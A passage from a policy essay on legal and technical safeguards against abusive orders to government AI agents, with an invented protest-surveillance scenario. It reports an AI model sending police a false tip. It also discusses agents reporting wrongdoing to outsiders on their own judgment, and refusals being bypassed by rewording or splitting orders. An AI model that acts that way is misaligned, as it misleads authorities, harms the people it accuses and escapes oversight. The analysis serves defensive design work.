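A more ambitious system would let an AI agent decide that an order was abusive and report it. This might catch abuses that no fixed trigger covered, but it could also produce many false accusations. If agents took a million actions a day and wrongly reported 0.01 percent of them, they would make 100 false reports a day, or 36,500 a year.

In July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's models, submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The tip was marked as spam, and the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (October 2026). The model was not exposing an abuse of power, but the case shows that an AI agent can send the authorities false information and that its developer may not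 notice for weeks. A similar false tip about a senator could do much more harm.

People could also exploit an agent that reported wrongdoing. An official might feed it forged evidence against a rival, or a foreign spy might pose as a congressional investigator and persuade it to hand over secrets. Anthropic's constitution for Claude says that, for now, the model should basically rule out reporting wrongdoing to outsiders without authorization.

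A government AI agent should have the much narrower power to refuse an abusive order and flag it for the inspector general and the congressional auditors, who would check the evidence before accusing anybody. The agent should not be able to choose a different recipient or contact the press. This arrangement would miss some abuses if the inspector general and the auditors both ignored the flag, but people would still make any accusation and answer for it.

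### Protecting the people who speak up

Since 1998, intelligence staff have had a legal way to take an "urgent concern" to Congress. They submit it to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it is credible. The agency head then has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees.

In August 2019 a CIA officer used this route to complain about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine. The inspector general found the complaint credible, but the acting director of national intelligence withheld it from Congress after consulting the Justice Department. The official channel worked only after the inspector general told the congressional committees that the complaint existed. The complaint later became public and led to Trump's first impeachment, and in April 2020 Trump dismissed the inspector general.

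Staff should be able to send a complaint directly to the senior members of both parties, with a copy to the inspector general. An agency could still retaliate by taking away the employee's security clearance, which usually ends an intelligence career. The law forbids this retaliation but leaves much of the enforcement to the executive branch. An employee should be able to challenge the loss of a clearance before a judge who can read the secret evidence.

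The logs that make AI agents easier to audit create another danger for whistleblowers. If a database records everyone who opens a file, an agency can quickly list the few people who could have reported what was in it. The serviceman who helped Ervin's staff would be much easier to find today. Employees need a way to point auditors to a record without opening it again, and agencies should have to get a judge's approval before searching access logs for the source of a complaint to Congress.

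The same protections should cover the staff of AI suppliers. They may not see what an agency asks a model to do, but they would probably notice a request to remove the model's refusals or give it a hidden loyalty to one person. Congress extended some protection to intelligence contractors in 2018, several years after Snowden was one. Suppliers' engineers also need to know which committee to contact and have access to a lawyer with a security clearance, because they could go to prison for telling the wrong person.

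### Notice, lawsuits and damages

American police who tap a phone in an ordinary criminal investigation must normally tell the target within 90 days of the end of the wiretap. FISA requires notice only if the government plans to use the evidence against the person in a legal proceeding. German intelligence agencies, by contrast, must generally tell a person that they intercepted their communications once doing so no longer endangers the purpose of the surveillance, and an independent commission must approve a delay beyond twelve months.

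Congress could require similar notice to Americans whose private data an AI agent had searched. A one-year delay would be a reasonable default, and a FISA Court judge could extend it to protect an investigation. Notice would let people prove that surveillance had happened, which the plaintiffs in *Laird* and *Clapper* could not do. But it might also alert a patient foreign spy, so the judge would sometimes have to extend the delay for many years.

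Britain lets people complain about surveillance without proof that it happened. Its Investigatory Powers Tribunal can examine an agency's secret files and then either rule for the person or say that it has made no finding in their favor. People who were never watched and people who were watched legally both get the second answer, so it reveals very little. In 2015 the tribunal found that Britain's electronic spying agency had illegally kept Amnesty International's communications. American courts couldn't copy this system outright, because the Constitution limits them to cases brought by people with a real injury, but Congress could let judges examine secret evidence in private instead of dismissing the case.

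Victims have occasionally won money after abuses were exposed. In 1978 an appeals court upheld awards of $1,000 each to three people whose letters the CIA had opened. The Socialist Workers Party, one of COINTELPRO's targets, won $264,000 in 1986, thirteen years after it sued. Such sums hardly deter an agency, and most victims can't wait that long.

A fixed payment to each person harmed would work better against AI, which can harm many people at once. At $1,000 each, the FBI's improper search for 19,000 donors to one congressional campaign would have cost $19 million. The payment should come out of the agency's own budget, not the general fund that the government normally uses to pay court judgments. Honest mistakes could become expensive, so Congress could let an agency pay less if it reported the violation itself and deleted the data.

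### AI for Congress and the courts

The Senate Intelligence Committee once had about 30 staff to oversee agencies with tens of thousands of employees, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute. AI could narrow this gap. The committee's investigation of CIA interrogation covered more than six million pages. At 500 tokens a page and $1 per million tokens, a model could process them all for about $3,000. It could compare what officials told Congress with what they wrote to each other, work that took the committee's staff years. People would still have to check the important findings, because a false accusation in a Senate report would damage the committee as well as the accused.

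Congress needs to run these systems on its own computers. In the interrogation inquiry, the CIA provided the network. Senator Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the committee, said the agency removed hundreds of documents after giving her staff access to them. A model can't read a document that the agency has withheld, though it might detect that an email is missing if the files include a reply to it.

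Courts could use AI more narrowly, to search an agency's logs for a person who sues over illegal surveillance. A model under the court's control could run the search and give the results to the judge alone. The search might take minutes, and it would be harder for an agency to resist than a request for thousands of files. The judge's own technical staff would have to test it, since missing an alias the person used could end a valid case.

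### The harm that leaks can do

The Church Committee acknowledged that publicity could endanger legitimate and expensive programs. Colby said in the CIA interview that the investigations of the 1970s caused "an awful lot of trouble abroad", because foreign partners feared that anything they told the agency would end up in the newspapers. He still thought refusing to cooperate would have been worse.

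Colby and the committees found a compromise that modern rules could follow. He told them a great deal about operations but asked to leave out agents' names, and they argued over only a couple of them. Congress usually needs to know what an agency did to Americans, under whose authority and how often, but it seldom needs to know which foreign official supplied a document.

Reporters can make similar distinctions. Hersh agreed in the early 1970s to delay a story about a secret CIA project to raise a Soviet submarine. Such restraint can also do harm. The New York Times held its report on warrantless surveillance for about a year at the White House's request while the program continued, and voters knew nothing about it in the 2004 election.

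Snowden's leak was much harder to contain. He took a vast number of documents, many of them about foreign intelligence and military matters, and left journalists to decide what to publish. In 2016 the House Intelligence Committee said most of the documents had nothing to do with Americans' privacy. The public can't verify how much damage the leak caused, because the government's assessments remain largely secret. But the phone records program affected nearly everyone with a phone, and Snowden had little reason to think the intelligence committees would expose it, because they had known about it for years.

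## A worked test of the safeguards against one illegal order

A president who wanted to punish a protest movement could encounter every kind of safeguard within a few hours, and a gap in one might make the others ineffective. This section tests the safeguards against an invented order from an invented president. In December 2026, 20,000 people march peacefully, with a permit, against a federal policy. That evening the president instructs AI agents at the FBI, the IRS and DHS to list the organizers, gather their messages and financial records, and open a tax or immigration case against each one. Nine of the 60 organizers are not citizens, and no official suspects any of the 60 of a crime.

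### How close the order is to real directives

The White House has previously wanted to know who pays for protests. In June 1969 Tom Charles Huston told the FBI that Nixon was especially interested in foreign influences on the New Left and in how it was financed, according to the Church Committee's staff report on the Huston Plan. At least one intelligence official saw only a very thin line between Nixon's security and political interests in such information.

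The closest modern directive is National Security Presidential Memorandum 7 (NSPM-7), which President Trump signed on September 25, 2025, two weeks after the killing of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk. The memorandum, the White House's *Countering Domestic Terrorism and Organized Political Violence* (2025), cites real attacks, including a shooting at an ICE facility the day before the signing. Trump told the FBI-led Joint Terrorism Task Forces to investigate the funders, officers and employees of organizations that aid political violence, and to step in before violence happens. He also told the IRS to refer tax-exempt groups that finance such violence, and their staff, to prosecutors. The memorandum lists "anti-capitalism" and hostility to traditional views on family among the "common threads" behind the violence.

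That December, Pam Bondi, then attorney general, ordered the FBI to compile a list of groups whose acts may constitute domestic terrorism. In *Implementing National Security Presidential Memorandum-7* (Bondi, 2025), she also told the task forces to map "the full network of culpable actors" in cases that other agencies referred to them.

Neither document authorizes the invented order. NSPM-7 requires agencies to obey the law, and a footnote in Bondi's memo forbids opening an investigation "based solely" on activities the First Amendment protects. But one broken window near the march could supply a second reason, and the investigation would no longer be based "solely" on protected activities. FIRE, a free speech организation, points out that a group can meet the definition of a domestic terrorist organization without itself having unlawful aims.

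Jindia and Benavidez (2026) say in *Enemies of the State*, a report for the advocacy group Free Press, that NSPM-7 coordinates the government's existing powers and adds no new ones. That makes it harder to resist than the Huston Plan in one respect, because an official asked for a subpoena or a tax review is being asked for something the agency does legally every day, whereas an official in 1970 could object that burglary was a crime.

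The FBI has set up a center to carry out the memorandum. Talking Points Memo's *FBI Builds Out National NSPM-7 Center to Track Dissent, Docs Show* reports that 13 IRS employees work there. An IRS spokesperson told CBS News that the agency was helping investigate people and groups that may be funding domestic terrorism or political violence. By November 2026 the IRS had opened at least four criminal investigations as part of the crackdown on left-wing groups, according to a New York Times report quoted in Political Wire's *IRS Opens Criminal Probes Into Left-Wing Groups* (2026). The pages of an internal memo that the Times saw didn't identify the subjects.

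Some of this work concerns serious crime. Techdirt's *Trump Admin’s Campaign Against ‘Radical Left Terrorism’* (2026) reports that the Justice Department has won convictions that sent some activists to prison for decades. *The IRS has launched at least 4 criminal probes into left-wing groups* (Walker, 2026) reports that the IRS memo also covered people police had arrested at protests outside Delaney Hall, an immigration jail in New Jersey, and that officials used facial recognition and tattoo databases to identify some demonstrators there. Investigating someone after an arrest is normal, but running a crowd through facial recognition goes further.

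The Minnesota case is closer to the invented order. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that after federal immigration agents killed Alex Pretti in Minneapolis in January 2026, DHS officials infiltrated group chats and obtained the financial records of left-leaning organizations that nobody had accused of a crime. *‘Go big and go loud’* (Feuer, Berzon and Londoño, 2026) reports that in late January a senior Justice Department official cited NSPM-7 as the basis for prosecuting demonstrators.

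DHS denies keeping a database of protesters. However, as Joffe-Block (2026) reported in *ICE denies having a protester database*, the departing head of ICE had written to Congress that ICE gathers information about anyone it suspects of "potentially unlawful activity". That could include some protesters.

### The order in normal conditions

| Safeguard | Under the law of December 2026 | Under the stronger form | Sign that it has failed |
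|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on data | Agents can read public posts and much of what their own agency holds | A list of organizers counts as 60 queries, each needing authority, and agents can't copy another agency's records in bulk | A database's own log shows reads that no approved query explains |
| Approval | A judge must approve a warrant for private messages, but many subpoenas for payment records need no judge | The FISA Court must approve the system and each target, and Congress has to authorize any system that looks for people to investigate | An organizer's file contains private records but no court order |
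| AI refusal | No statute requires the agents to refuse | Tested agents refuse, and the order stays blocked until someone else reviews it | An agent carries out the order after an official rewords it or splits it up |
| Audit | An inspector general may find the order months later | Auditors can read the order the same day | The IRS audits organizers far more often than similar taxpayers |
| Evidence | Congress probably depends on a leak | Senior members of both parties receive automatic reports | Organizers get letters from the IRS before Congress hears anything |

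The recent record on tax data is poor. An agency that wants someone's address from the IRS must first supply the person's name and an address, so that it can't run open-ended searches. Techdirt reported that a federal judge found the IRS had broken the law 42,695 times when it gave addresses to ICE. *The IRS Is Building a Vast System* (Asher-Schapiro, 2025) reports that the IRS's chief counsel, Andrew De Mello, had refused a request for more than 7 million addresses and lost his post two days later. Engineers kept working on the automated sharing system while the lawyers were still objecting.

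Tax law also lets the IRS share some information with officials investigating terrorist threats, including domestic ones. If the Justice Department described the march as such a threat, the agents would have an argument for opening the organizers' records.

The government has less freedom with data it must request from others. In the fall of 2026 a judge struck down a Justice Department policy of collecting states' unredacted voter records and checking them against immigration databases, according to Law360's *DOJ Policy Checking Voters' Immigration Status Banned*.

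The organizers' private messages are probably the best protected part of what the president wants. No judge should find probable cause against people nobody suspects of a crime. So the agents would turn to methods that don't need a judge's approval, such as administrative subpoenas, which an agency issues itself. House Oversight Democrats (2026) have demanded details of how DHS used them in Minnesota. The agents might also search messages already collected under Section 702. Before the law lapsed, Just Security warned that the government's portrayal of "antifa", a loose anti-fascist movement, as an international terrorist threat could encourage such searches. Under the stronger form, the court would refuse the whole order here.

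An agent designed to follow the law should find the tax cases easiest to refuse. Section 7217 of the tax code makes it a crime for the president to ask the IRS, directly or indirectly, to audit or investigate a particular taxpayer, and IRS employees must report any such request, as Doggett (2026), a Democratic congressman, reminded the head of the agency. But Congress wrote the section in 1998 with human employees in mind. It forbids asking an "officer or employee" of the IRS to investigate a "particular taxpayer", and the invented president has asked an AI agent and named no taxpayer. A court might well call that an indirect request, but an agent that read the words literally might comply, and since it isn't an employee, it would have no duty to report the request. Congress should extend the section to cover AI agents and requests that describe a group.

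The immigration cases are harder for an agent to judge. If one of the nine noncitizens has overstayed a visa, the case against that person may look lawful on its own. The agent would have to consider why it was checking these nine people and not the millions of others who might have overstayed. A terrorism label could affect more people. According to Just Security, once the government designates a group as a foreign terrorist organization, it can revoke the visas of the group's supporters, and members who became US citizens within the previous five years may lose their citizenship.

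This order would not trigger an automatic report if the agent obeyed it. The triggers proposed earlier cover searches for members of Congress, candidates, judges and journalists, along with overridden refusals and switched-off logs. A local protest organizer belongs to none of those groups, and an agent that obeys has made no refusal to override. Congress should add a trigger for any order that opens cases against several people because they are connected to the same protest, organization or publication.

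The committees might now struggle even to question witnesses. *Trump's Crackdown on Political Enemies Exposed in Leaked Memo* (Gibson, 2026), a partisan newsletter, reports that the administration wants agencies to get the president's approval before any federal employee testifies to Congress.

Under the law of December 2026, the agents would probably finish the list that evening and obtain at least some payment records within weeks. The tax cases would depend on whether someone at the IRS objected and succeeded in stopping them. Under the stronger form, any one of several safeguards could stop the order before an official received any organizer's private records.

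### If the president has dismissed the overseers

Suppose the president has already dismissed the inspectors general and replaced any agency lawyer likely to object. Under existing law, daily auditing would mostly end. Reports under Section 7217 go to the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration, whom the president can also dismiss. Judges would remain, but they can review only what someone brings to them. GAO would still have limited access to intelligence files. Congress could investigate if the other party controlled a chamber, as it will from January 2027, though an inquiry might take months.

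The stronger form does better because parts of it work even if people leave office. The databases would still block unapproved queries, and GAO would still hold the hashes that reveal later changes to the log. If the independent testers were gone, nobody could certify a retrained agent, so the agency would have to keep using the version that had passed. Engineers say such a system fails closed, meaning it stops when a safeguard is missing.

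The proposed 60-day limit fails this test. If the president emptied an oversight board, the agencies could keep running their AI agents for another 60 days, and agents that needed one evening for each order could carry out 60 orders. The agents' power to open cases against people should stop on the day no independent auditor is left to read the log. Their routine work, such as answering questions about tax forms, could continue. Any failure to stop would be easy to detect, because the log would show new cases dated after the auditors had left.

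### If the president has declared an emergency

When a US president declares a national emergency, he or she can use special powers that Congress has written into more than a hundred statutes. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, the president issues a proclamation and must name the statutes he or she intends to use.

An emergency expires after a year unless the president announces, in the 90 days before the anniversary, that it will continue. The president can renew an emergency any number of times. The emergency that Jimmy Carter declared during the Iran hostage crisis in 1979 lasted more than 45 years. Rozenshtein counted more than 40 continuing emergencies in October 2025.

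An expiry date on emergency powers does little if the person who holds them can also renew them. Congress is also supposed to consider every six months whether to end each emergency. The original law let the two chambers end one without the president's agreement, but after the Supreme Court ruled against such votes in 1983, Congress changed the law so that the president could veto the decision. In 2019 Congress voted twice to end the emergency that Trump had declared to build a border wall, and he vetoed both resolutions.

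An emergency declaration doesn't suspend the First Amendment, FISA or the tax privacy laws. It would give the president one useful new power, because an emergency law on economic sanctions allows the Treasury to freeze assets if it finds a foreign interest in them. In 2006 the Treasury froze the money of KindHearts, an Ohio charity, while it investigated alleged links to Hamas. More than three years passed before a judge ruled that the freeze had violated the Constitution. Agents that found one foreign donor among the organizers' payments could propose freezing the organizers' money too.

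The indirect effects may be larger. Rozenshtein argues that courts usually defer to presidents in an emergency, although in 1952 the Supreme Court stopped Harry Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War. He also expects AI-driven attacks to make emergencies nearly permanent, with the president's own AI systems perhaps deciding what counts as one.

Even the stronger safeguards have exceptions for urgent danger, which would let officials read messages before a judge ruled and override an agent's refusal. A false claim that the organizers were planning an attack that night would trigger both exceptions. A declared emergency should therefore never count as proof of imminent danger, and the official who overrides the agent should not be the one who certifies the danger to the court. The exceptions also shouldn't cover the last part of the order, opening a tax case, because that wouldn't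 prevent an attack the same night.

Rozenshtein suggests ending emergencies after 30 or 60 days unless renewed. The renewal should come from Congress, because a president who can renew alone would only have to sign more often. Rozenshtein accepts that a president could veto such a reform.

### Why shared weaknesses matter more than the number of checks

Suppose each of the five safeguards fails half the time. This rate is illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones. If the failures are independent, the chance that all five fail together is 0.5⁵, or about 3 percent. Now suppose that three of them work only as long as the president tolerates them, because the president can dismiss the auditor, replace the official who guards the data and order a different AI model. If those three always fail together, they count as one safeguard, and the chance that all five fail rises to 0.5³, or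 12.5 percent. If all five depend on the president in this way, the chance is 50 percent.

Adding more checks of the same kind wouldn't help. Ten checks that all depended on the president's tolerance would still fail together half the time, while two independent checks, each with the same failure rate, would both fail only a quarter of the time.

Improving each check has a limit too. If there is a 10 percent chance that the president disables all five at once, and each otherwise fails independently half the time, the order gets through in about 13 percent of cases. If better training and more staff cut each check's own failure rate to one in ten, the order would still get through in about 10 percent of cases, nearly always because the president had disabled all five.

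Switching off the log is another event of this kind, because the auditors then have nothing to read and the automatic reports may stop. The word "terrorism" is also a shared weakness. If the Justice Department applies it to the march, some tax records become accessible, a subpoena looks routine, an agent that accepts the department's legal opinions obeys, and an auditor finds the paperwork in order. Lawfare quotes Thomas Brzozowski, a former counterterrorism lawyer at the department, who called designating antifa a domestic terrorist organization "a political statement, not a legally operative act". Even if he is right about the law, a label can still change how officials and software treat a request.

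A designer can look for such weaknesses by asking which single decision would disable two checks at once, and can then give that decision to different people. For example, the court could decide for itself whether a march involved terrorism, and the people who run the agents could be denied control over the databases' own access logs.

### What the safeguards cost a lawful investigation

The safeguards would also apply to urgent investigations that nearly everyone supports. In this second invented case, a friendly foreign agency calls the FBI at 6 p.m. on a Friday to say that a man in Ohio has explosives and plans to attack a railroad station at noon on Sunday. It supplies his phone number. The FBI wants its AI agents to identify him, read his messages and find any accomplices. The delays below are guesses for the stronger form.

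| Safeguard | Delay | Information that investigators might miss |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on data | One hour, while two agencies approve the queries | Old messages that an agency has deleted |
| Approval | None at first, because the emergency exception applies | Signs of an unrelated plot, which the agents may not look for until a judge rules |
| AI refusal | 20 minutes, if the agent wrongly refuses and an official has to override it | Little, if the override works |
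| Audit | None | Leads that a nervous investigator decides not to follow |
| Evidence | None, because reports go out afterwards and a judge can delay them | None directly |

The total delay is 80 minutes out of 42 hours, or about 3 percent of the time available. If the attack were two hours away, the same delay would take up two-thirds of the time. The agencies that control the data would therefore need staff on duty all night with the authority to approve urgent queries within minutes.

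Deletion can destroy useful evidence, and faster approval can't bring it back. If the man discussed the plan with an accomplice six years ago and the agency has since deleted the messages, nobody can recover them from its files. The FBI might still find the accomplice through the man's phone or by questioning him.

The safeguards would hinder the investigation more if the warning didn't identify anyone. Suppose the foreign agency knew only that somebody in the Midwest was buying chemicals for a bomb. The FBI might want a model to search everyone's messages and purchases, which the stronger form would forbid unless Congress had authorized that kind of system. Such a search might find the bomber, but it could also produce thousands of false leads, too many for investigators to follow by Sunday.

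Markwayne Mullin, the secretary of homeland security, made the government's general case for Section 702 after it lapsed in June 2026. He said officials could do the work in other ways, but that losing the law made it "significantly more difficult" (Tuccille, 2026, *Congress Should Be in No Rush To Renew FISA's Section 702*). With the law, he said, they could "cut through a lot of the bureaucracy". His complaint is plausible, but collection was still running under the court's March approval, and in the quoted remarks he didn't mention a case that the lapse had harmed.

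In the chemicals case, the FBI could ask a judge to order sellers in the region to report unusual purchases. That might take a day longer than searching everyone's records, and occasionally a day would be too long.
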